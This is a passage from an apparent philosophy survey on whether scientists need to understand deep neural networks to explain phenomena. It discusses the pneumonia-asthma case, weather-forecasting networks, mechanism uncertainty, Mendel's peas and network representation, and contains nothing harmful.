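On Räz and Beisbart's reading, the model predicted well for the wrong reasons, and its users could not detect this because they did not understand the model. Sullivan (2022) uses the same case to support her own view in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*. She traces the problem to an assumption that the original researchers had stated in print. They assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which was false for asthmatics.

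In her reply to Shech and Tamir, Sullivan says the model found a real empirical link but did not represent the target of interest. The data recorded how patients fared with hospital treatment, but the doctors wanted to know how they would fare without it.

Sullivan seems to be right about where the error came from. The readable models learned the same pattern that the networks presumably learned, so a transparent network would have made the same mistake. A careful reader could also have questioned the assumption before anyone trained a model.

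But Räz and Beisbart can point out that people discovered the mistake by reading a model. This supports them only partly, because the researchers learned about the pattern in the data from a program other than the network and explained it with what they knew about hospitals.

Sullivan also says that the network's opacity was a greater barrier because the link was so uncertain, which seems to concede that opacity itself does some harm when the link is weak. If doctors had known exactly why the network gave asthmatics low scores, they would have had good reason to question the link.

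### Whether the network succeeded for the wrong reasons

Whether a network succeeds for the right reasons depends on the question being asked. Räz and Beisbart treat the asthma pattern as a spurious correlation, but asthma helped keep these patients alive because it got them into intensive care. If an administrator asks why asthmatics in her hospital rarely die of pneumonia, the correct answer includes their asthma. The same pattern would badly mislead a doctor who wants to know how dangerous it would be to send an asthmatic home.

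Premise B is also too strong if it covers every way a network can help. The strange rule about asthma led people to a correct explanation of why asthmatics had done so well, even though the rule was useless for deciding whom to send home. A network that relied on the wrong features could prompt a similar investigation, as long as someone noticed what it was doing.

B is much more plausible if scientists want to get the explanation from the network itself. If a network predicts anaemia only from the number of blood tests, a researcher will not find the cause of anaemia by studying it, however long she spends.

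### What a bound on the error can rule out

Räz and Beisbart suggest that a better theory of generalisation would help scientists tell the two kinds of network apart. Mathematicians might prove an upper bound on how badly a network performs on new data. Räz and Beisbart argue that if a network provably does well even in the worst case, it probably does not rely much on spurious correlations.

This works for correlations that are accidents of the sample. Perhaps every patient in the training set whose surname begins with Q happened to survive. The pattern will disappear among new patients, so a network that relied heavily on it would do worse on them. A good enough bound would rule that out.

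The asthma pattern is different because it also holds for new patients in the same hospitals. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die in intensive care and 30% would die at home. The training and test patients were all treated in hospital, so the network learns to assign asthmatics a 5% risk, and 5% of the asthmatics in the test set die. The network's estimate is right, and it will remain right for new patients who receive the same care. But if doctors rely on it and send asthmatics home, 30% of them will die.

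The doctors cannot learn of this from a bound like the one above. L_D(h) is the error on new cases from the same distribution as the training examples, and Sterkenburg and colleagues call that shared distribution a crucial assumption of the theory. The guarantee is "worst-case" because it holds for any such distribution, but it does not cover a change in the distribution after training, such as one caused by a new policy about who goes home.

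Doctors can even get a guarantee of this limited kind without knowing why networks generalise. Caruana and colleagues had 4,352 test patients. Suppose a network merely sorts such patients into those who will die and those who will survive. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that its error rate on the test patients lies within

√(ln 40 / (2 × 4,352)) ≈ 0.021

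of its true error rate. The doctors would then know to within about two percentage points how often the network is wrong about patients treated in the same way. They would have no idea how often it is wrong about asthmatics at home.

Räz and Beisbart acknowledge that the theorems would depend on assumptions about the data. Mathematicians could try to prove that a network does well under a range of distributions, including one in which asthmatics stay at home. But whoever chose the distributions would need to know about asthma and hospitals.

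Other theories of generalisation may not help either. According to one popular proposal, training tends to pick simple functions from those that fit the data. Even if this is true, training might well favour "asthma means lower risk", because it is a very simple pattern.

Premise C is therefore too strong in requiring scientists to know why networks generalise. Räz and Beisbart allow that someone could understand why one particular network performs well without a general theory. They think that, since so many networks succeed, there is probably a general reason, and that knowing it would probably show us what kinds of features networks use. If so, it would be more useful than a bound, because scientists need to know about the features.

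### Whether outside evidence is enough

Researchers can study the features in several ways without looking at a network's weights. In the pneumonia case, they trained a readable model on the same data and considered how doctors had treated the patients. In principle, they could also have run an experiment that randomly selected which patients to treat at home. But Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to get better data, and sending asthmatics home to see how many die would be indefensible.

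The researchers could also have changed the asthma entry in each patient's record and checked how the network's prediction changed. As far as Sullivan knows, nobody applied current explanation methods to the network itself. The dataset of 14,199 pneumonia patients has 46 features, so it would be easy to test them one at a time, and there are only 1,035 pairs (46 × 45 / 2). But if every feature were a yes or no, there would be 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, possible records, and these tests could easily miss a pattern that depended on many features at once.

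Scientists can already learn something about the network by changing entries in this way, which supports the Negative Thesis. But such tests show only how the network uses the features it is given. The 46 features in the pneumonia data do not include intensive care, so even a perfect description of how the network used them would not have mentioned the treatment that saved the patients.

Outside evidence can do a lot and is sometimes necessary. Its main weakness is that researchers have to know what to test. They can use a readable model to find candidates, but only among the patterns it can learn. On the dataset with 14,199 patients, the new readable model scored 0.857 on the measure of ranking described above, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The old network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so it had probably learned little that the readable model missed. Where networks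 do far better than any readable model, they have presumably learned many patterns that the readable models missed, and scientists would like to identify those patterns.

Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, sides with Räz and Beisbart and uses a similar point to argue for a qualified pessimism. The argument draws on Boge's idea of opacity about what a network has learned. Deep Patient might have learned an important new connection between patients' medical histories and schizophrenia, but scientists would have to extract it with methods such as saliency maps, which may not be reliable.

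Justin's main evidence is the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's comparison of two studies of the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. In the older study, Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded the activity of individual brain cells while a monkey reached for one of eight buttons. They used a formula to turn each cell's activity into an arrow, then added the arrows. The resulting arrow pointed close to the direction of the monkey's reach. The researchers had chosen which aspects of the activity to include in the formula, so their success was some evidence that these aspects help to control movement.

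In the newer study, Sussillo and colleagues had two monkeys move a cursor on a screen through a device that read their brain activity. The monkeys did significantly better when a trained network translated the activity than when a simpler mathematical model did. But nobody knew which aspects of the activity the network was using. Justin concludes that the network did not help scientists better understand how the motor cortex works.

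This is a good example of better prediction without better explanation. It doesn't quite prove that scientists need to understand the network, because nobody compared what they could explain before and after learning more about it. Scientists might also discover what the simpler model had missed by doing more experiments on monkeys. But then they would have learned from the network only that the simpler model had missed something. To get more from the network, they would have to find out what it had learned.

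### Whether a limit amounts to a need

Even if understanding networks better would let scientists explain more, it doesn't follow that they must understand networks better to gain explanatory understanding. A woman with poor eyesight might read more easily with new glasses and still be able to read with her old ones. Räz and Beisbart need to show that what scientists now know about networks is too little for a reasonable degree of explanatory understanding, since the Negative Thesis is not about maximal understanding.

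They are aware of a version of this problem, and say they are not making the trivial point that a more accurate network would be more useful. When a network reproduces a phenomenon, they think scientists must also understand how and why it does so, including where its success ends. This claim has the right form, because it is about what is necessary, but it is too strong if it means that scientists must always look inside the network. The pneumonia researchers worked out that the predictions would fail for asthmatics at home without having worked out how the networks made those predictions.

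Räz and Beisbart also consider the objection that every model has some properties nobody understands, and that many of these don't matter for a given purpose. They reply that scientists don't know other important things about networks. For example, nobody knows in general whether gradient descent finds the best function a network could compute. They add that explanatory understanding requires answers to explanatory questions, whatever the purpose.

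The example about gradient descent is not very convincing, because a doctor can measure how accurate her network is without knowing whether a better one was possible. The point about explanatory questions is correct, but people's purposes still affect which questions they ask. The administrator who wants to know why asthmatics rarely die in her hospital has a good answer once she learns about intensive care. A researcher who wants to know how age, blood pressure and kidney function jointly affect the risk may need to know how the network combines them.

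Räz and Beisbart have a better reply to the objection that reliance on a spurious correlation is a problem with the link and has nothing to do with understanding the model. They answer that scientists often don't know which features a network uses or how it combines them for a given input, and that this is a gap in scientists' knowledge of the network itself. That seems right, even though scientists also need evidence about the world to tell whether those features produce the phenomenon.

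### What survives of the argument

The argument is most defensible when it does not require a general theory of generalisation. If scientists want to take an explanation from a network, they need to know roughly which features it uses and how it combines them. They also need evidence from outside the network that those features help to produce the phenomenon. If they only want the network to suggest where to look, they can often manage with less.

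Whether scientists need to understand networks better than they do now depends on the case. When the inputs are a few dozen named features without complicated interactions, present methods may be good enough, and the Negative Thesis can hold even for explanatory understanding. When the inputs are thousands of pixels or the activity of many brain cells, scientists often cannot yet say what the network has learned. They must understand the network better before they can use what it has learned to explain the phenomenon.

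This refutes the looser version of the thesis but not the strict one. A single success with a poorly understood network would establish the strict version.

In her paper on inductive risk, Sullivan comes close to accepting this narrower argument. She writes that researchers must extract from a network the ways its output depends on its input, and check that the network really works like that, before they can compare these dependencies with the world. She thinks the limitations of current methods do not prevent scientists from understanding certain low-stakes phenomena, but can prevent understanding when a mistake would have serious social consequences.

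On that view, the Negative Thesis fails in high-stakes cases because a mistake could do harm. Räz and Beisbart argue instead that it fails because scientists cannot give an explanation they don't have, which applies equally to a network whose mistakes would harm nobody.

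## What is missing: the link, the mechanism or the explanation

A meteorologist trains a network on records of past weather. At noon she gives it the latest measurements, and it correctly predicts a thunderstorm over Bern that evening. She still cannot say why the storm occurred, and philosophers disagree about what she lacks. A lack of knowledge about the network would count against the Negative Thesis. If she instead lacks evidence about the atmosphere or a theory of storms, she may be able to get it without understanding the network any better.

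Weather networks of this kind exist. Beisbart takes his main example from Weyn and colleagues, who in 2021 described networks that predict four variables, including the temperature two metres above the ground, on a global grid. The networks used the same kind of data from two earlier times, along with some information about terrain and sunlight. An ensemble of 32 such networks made forecasts only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, although Weyn and colleagues put almost no knowledge of meteorology into them.

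### Evidence from outside the model

On Sullivan's view, the usual obstacle is link uncertainty, which scientists reduce with evidence from outside the model. In her reply to Shech and Tamir, she argues that whether a detail of a model is relevant depends on what someone wants to understand. The programming language makes no difference to what the meteorologist can learn about storms. But it may matter a great deal to an engineer who wants to understand how the forecasting system behaves in daily use, because some languages guard against certain errors while a program is running.

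This is right, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The meteorologist has already chosen the storm as her target. Sullivan's critics can agree that relevance depends on the target and still claim that, for this target, it matters which features of the weather the network uses.

Shech and Tamir divide link uncertainty into two kinds. "Unintended representational uncertainty" is about whether the data and the model represent the target properly. "Empirical justification uncertainty" is about whether the model has an empirical connection to the target. Suppose all the meteorologist's measurements come from valleys. Her network may forecast the readings at those stations very well, which gives it a good empirical connection, but still misrepresent the weather in the mountains.

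Sullivan largely welcomes the division and treats the pneumonia model as having a good empirical connection but a poor representation. She suspects that the division does not change how opacity affects understanding, but she leaves the question open.

She disagrees more sharply with Shech and Tamir about what people can understand with a machine learning model. They propose that people understand only how the features in the model's data are related, and they think it inappropriate to expect a causal explanation of why a feature is predictive. The meteorologist could learn from the network that humid air at noon tends to precede evening storms, but not why.

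Sullivan accepts that this is sometimes true, but objects that it makes the model itself the target of understanding. That seems a little unfair, because a relation between humidity and storms is in the weather records whether or not anyone trains a network on them. Her better objection is that scientists can go further and use relations in the data as a means to something else. She draws on earlier work with Insa Lawler, in which they distinguished a model that is an explanation from one that induces an explanation.

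Suppose the meteorologist notices that her network predicts storms after warm, humid noons. She reasons that such air rises and cools, its water vapour condenses, and the heat released drives the air higher still. She then sends up weather balloons to check. The network has led her to an explanation that it may not itself contain. Sullivan says this is why most machine learning models provide only how-possibly explanations, which further research has to support.

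If scientists build the explanation themselves, it is easier to see why Sullivan thinks opacity does little harm. But the meteorologist started by noticing that her network responds to humidity. Much of the disagreement between Sullivan and her critics is about whether noticing this already counts as understanding the model.

### Whether scientists can secure the link without knowing the model

Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, deny that scientists can establish the link without knowing something about the model. To show that her network has a suitable link to storms, the meteorologist must show that the features it uses are related to storms, which she can't do without knowing what those features are. So the Positive Thesis, which requires a link, seems to require knowledge of the model too, and it thereby undermines the Negative Thesis.

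This holds for some links but not for all. A nurse can check one thermometer against another without knowing how either works. Similarly, the meteorologist can compare a thousand forecasts with the weather that followed, without looking inside the network. This gives her good evidence of a link between the network's output and the atmosphere, which is enough if she only wants to know whether to cancel a concert.

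A tally of successful forecasts is not enough if she wants to take an explanation from the network. In Bern, warm, humid noons and thunderstorms are both most common in summer. One network might predict storms mainly from humidity and another mainly from the height of the sun, and their forecasts might agree on most days. The tally would then support both networks about equally. To find out whether she can learn anything about humidity from her network, she has to know whether it uses humidity. Räz and Beisbart are right about links of this second, more detailed kind, which are the ones that matter for explanatory understanding.

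Sullivan comes close to agreeing. In her reply, she says a central question is "which aspects of how the model works need to be known" to reduce link uncertainty in a particular case. She adds that scientists generally already know enough about a model's high-level decision points and can validate the model by external checks, such as comparing it with other models.

So the argument from inseparability refutes, at most, the stronger version of the Negative Thesis, on which scientists need no understanding of the model. If the link requires some knowledge of the model, then r, the amount of understanding they need, is greater than zero. But the thesis itself is only that r is no greater than n, the amount they have now, and the link's dependence on the model doesn't show whether r exceeds n.

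Sullivan and her opponents Shech and Tamir agree that if several interpretability methods pick out the same features as most important, scientists need to know less about how the network makes its estimates. That is reasonable if the methods have different weaknesses, but methods can share a fault, as the five that Clark and colleagues tried on their watermarked photographs seem to have done.

### How a network works and what it has learned

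Florian Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity, which helps to specify the knowledge in dispute. People may not know how a network works, including how training turns data into a particular set of weights. Or they may not know what it has learned, meaning what about the data makes its predictions succeed. Boge thinks the second kind is peculiar to deep learning and is the main obstacle to scientists' understanding of the mechanisms behind their data. A conventional simulation can also be too complicated to follow, but its programmers know what they have put into it.

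Boge compares two studies to show that people can reduce one kind of opacity without changing the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks to sort patterns of dots. They measured during training how much information each layer carried about the input and about the correct answer, and concluded that learning has two phases. (Later work found that whether the two phases appear depends on the activation function.) What the dots stood for made no difference to their study.

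Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found out what their networks relied on without studying the layers. They trained networks to pick out simulated particle collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle. Then they reweighted the data so that a chosen quantity, such as the particle's mass, no longer helped to tell these collisions from ordinary ones, and checked how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, the networks could no longer tell the collisions apart once the information about mass was removed. For another, they still had some success until the physicists also removed a quantity connected with the angles at which particles fly off.

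The physicists' method supports the Negative Thesis, because it shows that present techniques can sometimes reveal what a network has learned. But the physicists had simulated the data and knew which quantities to try. Boge points out that they would lack this knowledge in a real discovery. If a network picked up traces of a particle that no theory predicts, physicists might not know which quantity to remove, or even have a concept for it.

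It is unclear whether the question of what a network has learned concerns the model or the link between the model and its target. Räz and Beisbart treat it as a question about the model, because they focus on how the model behaves in general and not on how it relates to a particular target. Boge and Mosig object in *Put it to the Test*, a set of talk slides, that it concerns the link, because the question is what the network has learned about that target.

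Both sides are partly right. The network's storm forecasts depend on the humidity reading, which is a fact about the network and would be true even if somebody had invented all the readings. The meteorologist also needs to know that the readings describe the air over Bern, which is a fact about the link. Counting both facts as knowledge of the link makes the Negative Thesis easier to defend, but only by relabelling part of what she needs to know. She still has to find out what her network responds to, and the relabelling doesn't help her if she can't do that with present methods.

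### A weather forecast as an argument

In his 2025 paper, Beisbart argues instead that scientists usually do not know whether a network contains an explanation of what it predicts.

He starts with what he calls the "simple setting". A scientist has trained an ordinary network without building much knowledge of the subject into it. She can interpret its input and output, and she uses it to predict that something is the case. He asks whether she thereby understands why it is the case. He deliberately limits the question to a single prediction, and the scientist need not know what the network does with the data.

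Beisbart treats an explanation as an argument that leads to a statement of the thing it explains. A network's prediction can take this form too. For the storm over Bern, the argument is roughly:

- (i) At noon, the temperature, pressure and other quantities in the input had the values x.
- (d) The values of the output quantities in the evening depend on x in the way that the network's function f specifies.
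- (r) Therefore, in the evening, these quantities had the values y = f(x).

y contains a pattern that meteorologists recognise as a thunderstorm. If (i) and (d) are true, so is (r). But a good argument for a conclusion does not always explain why it is true. For example, we can infer from a falling barometer that a storm is coming, but the barometer does not explain the storm.

An explanation has to contain something more. Some philosophers think it needs a law of nature, others a cause or a mechanism, and others a pattern of reasoning that also covers many other phenomena. Beisbart leaves open who is right, so that his result does not depend on any one theory of explanation. Premise (d) does not visibly supply any of these. It is only the claim that conditions in the evening depend on conditions at noon in whatever way f specifies. Perhaps (d) breaks down into smaller assumptions, one of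 which is a law or describes how humid air rises, but someone who has only trained and run the network cannot tell.

Compare a conventional computer simulation of the weather. Its programmers assume that air obeys the Navier-Stokes equations, or an approximation to them. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

ρ(∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + ρg,

where u is the fluid's velocity, ρ its density, p the pressure, μ the viscosity and g the acceleration due to gravity. On the left is the mass of a small volume of fluid times its acceleration, and on the right are the forces that pressure, internal friction and gravity exert on it, all per unit of volume. The equation is Newton's second law applied to a fluid. Weather models use more complicated versions and add equations for heat and moisture.

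If we write the simulation's forecast as an argument, these equations replace premise (d). They are laws of nature, or follow directly from them, and each term stands for something that happens to the air. They also apply to water in a pipe or blood in an artery, so they unify many phenomena. Nobody has reason to think that the weather network could predict blood flow.

Meteorologists can learn from a simulation with too many steps for any human to follow, because they know which laws it contains. Beisbart concludes that this kind of opacity, which Paul Humphreys made famous, is not what stops networks from explaining. Meteorologists lack a comparable description of what the network does, in terms of air and water instead of units and weights. Beisbart agrees with Sullivan that people need not know every step, but he thinks they must know much more than the network's task.

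### Where the five conditions fail

Beisbart draws five conditions for explanatory understanding from accounts such as those of Hills and de Regt. The meteorologist must have an explanation, the explanation must be correct, and she must accept it, have good reasons for accepting it, and be able to use it. These conditions resemble the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

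For the reasons just given, she fails to meet the first condition, or at least cannot tell whether she meets it. A smaller difficulty is that the argument from (i) to (r) contains a lot of irrelevant information, which an explanation should not. Her question is about one storm, but the output covers the whole globe. Beisbart does not rely on this difficulty, because a different network might output only "thunderstorm".

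The explanation must also be correct, at least in central respects. Good forecasts are evidence that f gives the right values. If the network contains an explanation, they are also some evidence for that explanation, because it would be surprising if false information about causes led to so many correct predictions. But a merely possible explanation might predict just as well, and it is difficult to check an explanation that nobody has stated.

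The meteorologist can accept premises (i) and (d), and even that there is a correct explanation somewhere in the network. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is when you don't know yourself. That trust is reasonable, but the meteorologist still doesn't know what the explanation is, which makes it difficult for her to accept it.

The fourth condition is that someone who understands the storm has certain abilities, such as being able to work out what drier air would have changed. The meteorologist might run the network thousands of times and develop a feel for what it will predict, as an experienced forecaster does for the weather. Beisbart counts this as some objectual understanding rather than explanatory understanding, because her expectations do not rest on an explanation. Even if somebody extracted the explanation from the network, it might have too many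 parameters for her to reason with.

She also needs reasons to think that the network contains the right explanation. A long record of correct forecasts supports (d), but (d) is not yet an explanation. She would have better reasons if she knew that the network used quantities that really contribute to storms. She could know this from existing meteorology, but then she would be relying on an explanation she already had. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". His example is a network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation after researchers built two of Newton's other laws into it.

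This problem might be avoidable if a network made correct predictions in an extremely wide range of cases. It would then be hard to believe that the network relied on mere correlations, even if nobody knew what laws or causes it had picked up. Beisbart has no objection to this argument in principle, but in 2025 he thought that networks had too narrow a range for it to work. Later networks could have a wider one. Even then, the meteorologist would be in the same position as Berta's friend, confident that there is an explanation but unable to give it.

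The last four failures largely follow from the first, because nobody can check, accept, use or justify an explanation that nobody has formulated. If researchers could read explanations out of networks, most of the problem would disappear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. But they are concerned with explaining networks. The meteorologist might learn from an extracted explanation exactly why her network predicted a storm, though she would learn why the storm happened only if the steps in the network corresponded to what happened in the atmosphere.

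### Good evidence for the link and still no explanation

Suppose the meteorologist checks her network for ten years, in every season and on every continent, and it is almost always right. She has excellent evidence that the dependencies in the network also hold in the atmosphere, so link uncertainty is very low on one natural reading of Sullivan's term. But she can't explain the storm any better than she could on the first day.

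Beisbart uses this possibility to argue that link uncertainty is not the main obstacle. He says that scientists may not know whether the network arrives at anything that could explain the storm, and that this uncertainty has nothing to do with the link. If the network does arrive at a possible explanation, they may not know whether it is the actual one. This second uncertainty may be part of link uncertainty, but Beisbart finds Sullivan's definition unclear on the point.

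Sullivan can reply that she never expected a forecast to include its own explanation. In her view, the model induces an explanation and need not contain one. Beisbart does not dispute this. He presents the simple setting as only one way of using a network, and he accepts that repeated runs can help scientists identify a cause. His argument therefore counts against the Negative Thesis only where scientists want the network to supply the explanation, as a theory would.

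### The missing mechanism

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, proposes that what scientists lack is knowledge of a mechanism. A network finds that some quantities carry information about others. "Mechanism uncertainty" is uncertainty about which causal mechanism lies behind such a dependency. Jensen thinks the real obstacle to understanding is mechanism uncertainty, not link uncertainty, and that Sullivan overstates the role of networks in providing explanations.

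Jensen also questions Sullivan's analogy between networks and toy models such as Schelling's checkerboard. Schelling began with a mechanism, people moving house because of their preferences, but had no evidence that it operated in any city. The meteorologist already has a lot of evidence about the weather. She lacks a mechanism, and more evidence that the network fits the weather would not give her one.

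Jensen suggests that we should instead see networks as phenomenological models, which describe how quantities are related and are well supported by data, but leave the mechanism open. A standard example is a formula that Johannes Rydberg published in the late nineteenth century for the light that hydrogen gives off:

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²).

Here λ is the wavelength, R is a constant of about 1.097 × 10⁷ per metre, and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, with n₂ the larger. For n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 3, the bracket is 1/4 − 1/9 = 5/36, and the wavelength is about 656 nanometres, hydrogen's red line. The formula is very accurate, but it does not explain why hydrogen gives off only these wavelengths. Niels Bohr offered an explanation in 1913 with his model of the atom, in which an electron can have only certain energies and gives off light when it drops from a higher one to a lower one.

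*Machine learning and theory-ladenness* (2026) also compares machine learning models with phenomenological models, and argues that people build the former with little regard for the relevant field's theories. Weyn and colleagues' weather networks fit this description well. It is unsurprising that scientists cannot find a mechanism in such a network, since nobody put one in and training rewards only accurate predictions.

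How far Jensen and Sullivan disagree depends on what "link" means. Sullivan's definition of link uncertainty mentions both causes and dependencies. If evidence of dependencies is enough to establish a link, a well-tested network has little link uncertainty but may have much mechanism uncertainty. If the link has to be causal, the two kinds of uncertainty overlap. Sullivan worries that Deep Patient's patterns may reflect how a hospital works rather than what makes people ill. This looks very much like mechanism uncertainty, and Jensen's term describes what is missing more precisely than "link uncertainty" does.

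### Several mechanisms for the same data

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that even perfect knowledge of a network may not reveal the mechanism, because very different mechanisms can produce exactly the same data. In the nineteenth century, many people believed that bad air caused epidemics. Foul smells, damp and poor drainage predicted outbreaks, and cleaning up often improved people's health. But these facts also fitted the germ theory, because dirty water and waste exposed people to germs. Settling the matter took new kinds of evidence, such as comparisons between water sources and laboratory experiments with microbes. More records of smells and deaths might not have settled it.

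McCormick works this out for Gregor Mendel's peas. In Mendel's theory, each plant has two copies of a hereditary factor for each trait and passes on one of them at random. Round is dominant over wrinkled, and yellow over green. A hybrid has one copy of each kind. When two hybrids are crossed, the offspring is wrinkled only if both parents pass on the wrinkled copy, so the chance of a wrinkled pea is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the chance of a round one is 3/4. Likewise, the chance of a yellow pea is 3/4. Since the two traits are inherited independently, 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the peas are round and yellow.

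McCormick then invents a rival theory without any inheritance. For every pea, nature tosses one weighted coin for shape and one for colour, each with a 3/4 chance of the dominant form. The two theories make the same predictions about the offspring of hybrids. They come apart if a breeder crosses a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant, which can pass on only wrinkled and green copies:

| Parents and theory | Round, yellow | Round, green | Wrinkled, yellow | Wrinkled, green |
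|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hybrids, Mendel | 56.25% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| Two hybrids, coins | 56.25% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| Hybrid and wrinkled green, Mendel | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Hybrid and wrinkled green, coins | 56.25% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 6.25% |

Someone who counts only the offspring of hybrids can count a million peas and still have no evidence for one theory over the other. McCormick states more generally that if two mechanisms would produce the same data but imply different answers to a question, any method that gives a single answer will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. Because the data look the same, the method gives the first answer with the same probability, q, under both mechanisms. It is wrong with probability 1 − q if the first answer is true and at least q if the second is, and one of these must be 1/2 or more.

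McCormick also trained small networks on simulated peas. Sixty trained only on the offspring of hybrids, and sixty trained on four labelled kinds of cross. All had to predict the offspring of a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one. Among the most accurate networks in each group, the average disagreement was 0.095 in the first group and 0.029 in the second, where 0 means that all the networks give the same probabilities. This is weaker evidence than the table, because the second group had trained on the cross it was tested on, so its networks could agree without having learned anything like Mendel's laws.

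McCormick recommends that scientists state their assumptions about the mechanism and about how their measurements relate to it, and collect data that can distinguish between rival mechanisms. Scientists can do this and still use complex models. McCormick also accepts that evidence which only narrows down the possibilities is valuable, provided that scientists say that is all it does.

Both Jensen and McCormick seem at first to support the Negative Thesis. Rydberg's formula is completely transparent but explains nothing about hydrogen. A network trained only on the offspring of hybrids could be just as transparent, and a breeder who understood it perfectly would still not learn whether factors or coins were at work. In such cases scientists need an experiment or a theory, which research on networks cannot replace.

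However, it does not follow that scientists can do without understanding the network. Rydberg's formula was useful to Bohr because he could read it. It gave him a definite fact to explain, that the wavelengths depend on the difference between the inverse squares of two whole numbers. If a network had predicted the wavelengths equally well but nobody could say how they depended on the whole numbers, it would have given him little more to explain than a table of measurements. Scientists have to know what a dependency is before they can look for the mechanism behind it. When they cannot find this out by probing the network or analysing the data in some other way, they face opacity as well as mechanism uncertainty.

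### Whether a network represents the weather

Scientists learn from Schelling's board because they treat a coin as a household and a square as a place to live, but nobody treats a particular weight in the weather network as a gust of wind. Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that ordinary networks therefore do not represent their targets the way scientific models normally do. Users of a model normally match some of its parts to parts of the target and reason from one to the other, while users of a network just read off a result and conclude that it holds in the world.

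Deep networks are hard to understand because of their structure as well as their size. A linear model may have too many terms for anyone to survey, but each weight still shows how the outcome changes when one feature increases and the others stay the same. In a deep network, the effect of one weight depends on many others, and a single unit often responds to a strange mixture of features.

Sullivan argued in 2023 that networks represent their targets much as highly idealised toy models do. Kieval agrees that people who build networks make idealising choices, but replies that these choices are not enough for representation if nobody interprets the network's parts. On a more permissive view, a model represents something if people can use the model to draw justified conclusions about it. Networks might pass this test, but Kieval worries that "representation" would then mean very little.

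Kieval's solution is to build knowledge of the target into a network's design. For example, the designers of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made its estimates of the distances between amino acids respect the triangle inequality. This is the rule that a direct path between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Kieval thinks such choices give scientists some reason to believe that what the network learns reflects real structure, even if they cannot say exactly what it has learned.

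That may be a good reason to trust its predictions, but it brings scientists only slightly closer to an explanation. The triangle inequality holds for any three points in space, so it rules out impossible shapes but doesn't explain why a protein folds into one possible shape rather than another.

Other philosophers are more willing to grant that networks represent their targets, but are not much more optimistic about explanation. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that networks represent their targets, but that we generally have no good reason to think they encode fine detail. Freeborn thinks that networks often track real regularities, but that their internal terms do not correspond to those of the target. If so, the weather network may represent the weather well as a whole, yet the meteorologist may find no part of the network that stands for rising air.

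### What each diagnosis means for the thesis

Most of these diagnoses can be true together, because a scientist may lack several things. But the work needed depends on what is missing, and only some of it involves understanding networks.

| Diagnosis | What scientists lack | Remedy | Consequence for the Negative Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan | Evidence that links the model to the phenomenon | Trials, observations and comparisons with other models | It holds if scientists already know enough about the model to secure the link |
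| Shech and Tamir | A proper representation of the target, or an empirical connection to it | Better data, tests and study of the hidden layers | It may hold for relations in the data, but the model should not be expected to explain them |
| Räz and Beisbart | Knowledge of the features behind the network's success | Better understanding of networks | It fails for explanatory understanding |
| Beisbart | A known explanation inside the network | A description of what the network does in terms of the target | It fails if the network has to supply the explanation, but may hold if scientists build their own |
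| Boge | Knowledge of what the network has learned | Methods that reveal this, and concepts to describe it | It fails for discoveries that present methods cannot interpret, if such knowledge counts as knowledge of the model |
| Jensen | The causal mechanism behind a dependency | Research into causes | It can hold once scientists know what the dependency is |
| McCormick | Data and assumptions that tell rival mechanisms apart | New experiments and explicit assumptions | Understanding the network is not enough, but may still be necessary |
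| Kieval | An interpretation that connects the network's structure with the target | Networks designed around knowledge of the target | It may hold for well-designed networks, though good design alone does not explain |

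## Whether scientists can understand deep neural networks

On several of these diagnoses, scientists have to examine the network to find out what it uses or what it has learned. Whether the Negative Thesis fails temporarily or permanently therefore depends on how far research on networks can get. People often say that nobody can understand a deep neural network, but they can mean very different things by "understand" and "cannot".

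### What "cannot understand" could mean

Someone who wants to understand a network may only want its equations and weights, so that she can repeat the calculation. She may want the learned algorithm, the procedure that training produced, described in few enough steps for a person to reason with. She may want to know why training yields networks that generalise. Or she may want to predict roughly what the network will do with new inputs before she runs it.

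"Cannot" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that no investigator could ever succeed, however clever and well equipped, or only that no human could succeed unaided, although a human with a computer might. It could also mean that the work is possible but would take far too long in practice, or that nobody has managed it yet.

This gives sixteen claims, and only some of them have defenders:

| What people would know | Impossible in principle | Impossible for unaided humans | Impossible in practice | Not achieved at present |
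|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations and weights | Nobody thinks so | True of keeping all the weights in mind at once | Only for outsiders, if a company keeps its weights secret | Only for the same outsiders |
| Learned algorithm | A few philosophers, on particular theories of explanation | Widely held for large networks | Some people infer it from results on computational hardness | Widely held for large networks |
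| Why training yields networks that generalise | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone | Widely held, except for simple models |
| Behaviour on new inputs | Nobody, since anyone with the weights can run the network | Widely held | Widely held, if it means every possible input | Widely held, apart from some broad regularities |

The top row is uncontroversial. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a machine computes, the algorithm it uses, and how it physically carries out that algorithm. They think people know essentially everything about networks at the physical level. They compare an interpretability researcher, who studies the inner workings of networks, to a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of the body but still doesn't understand the body as a whole.

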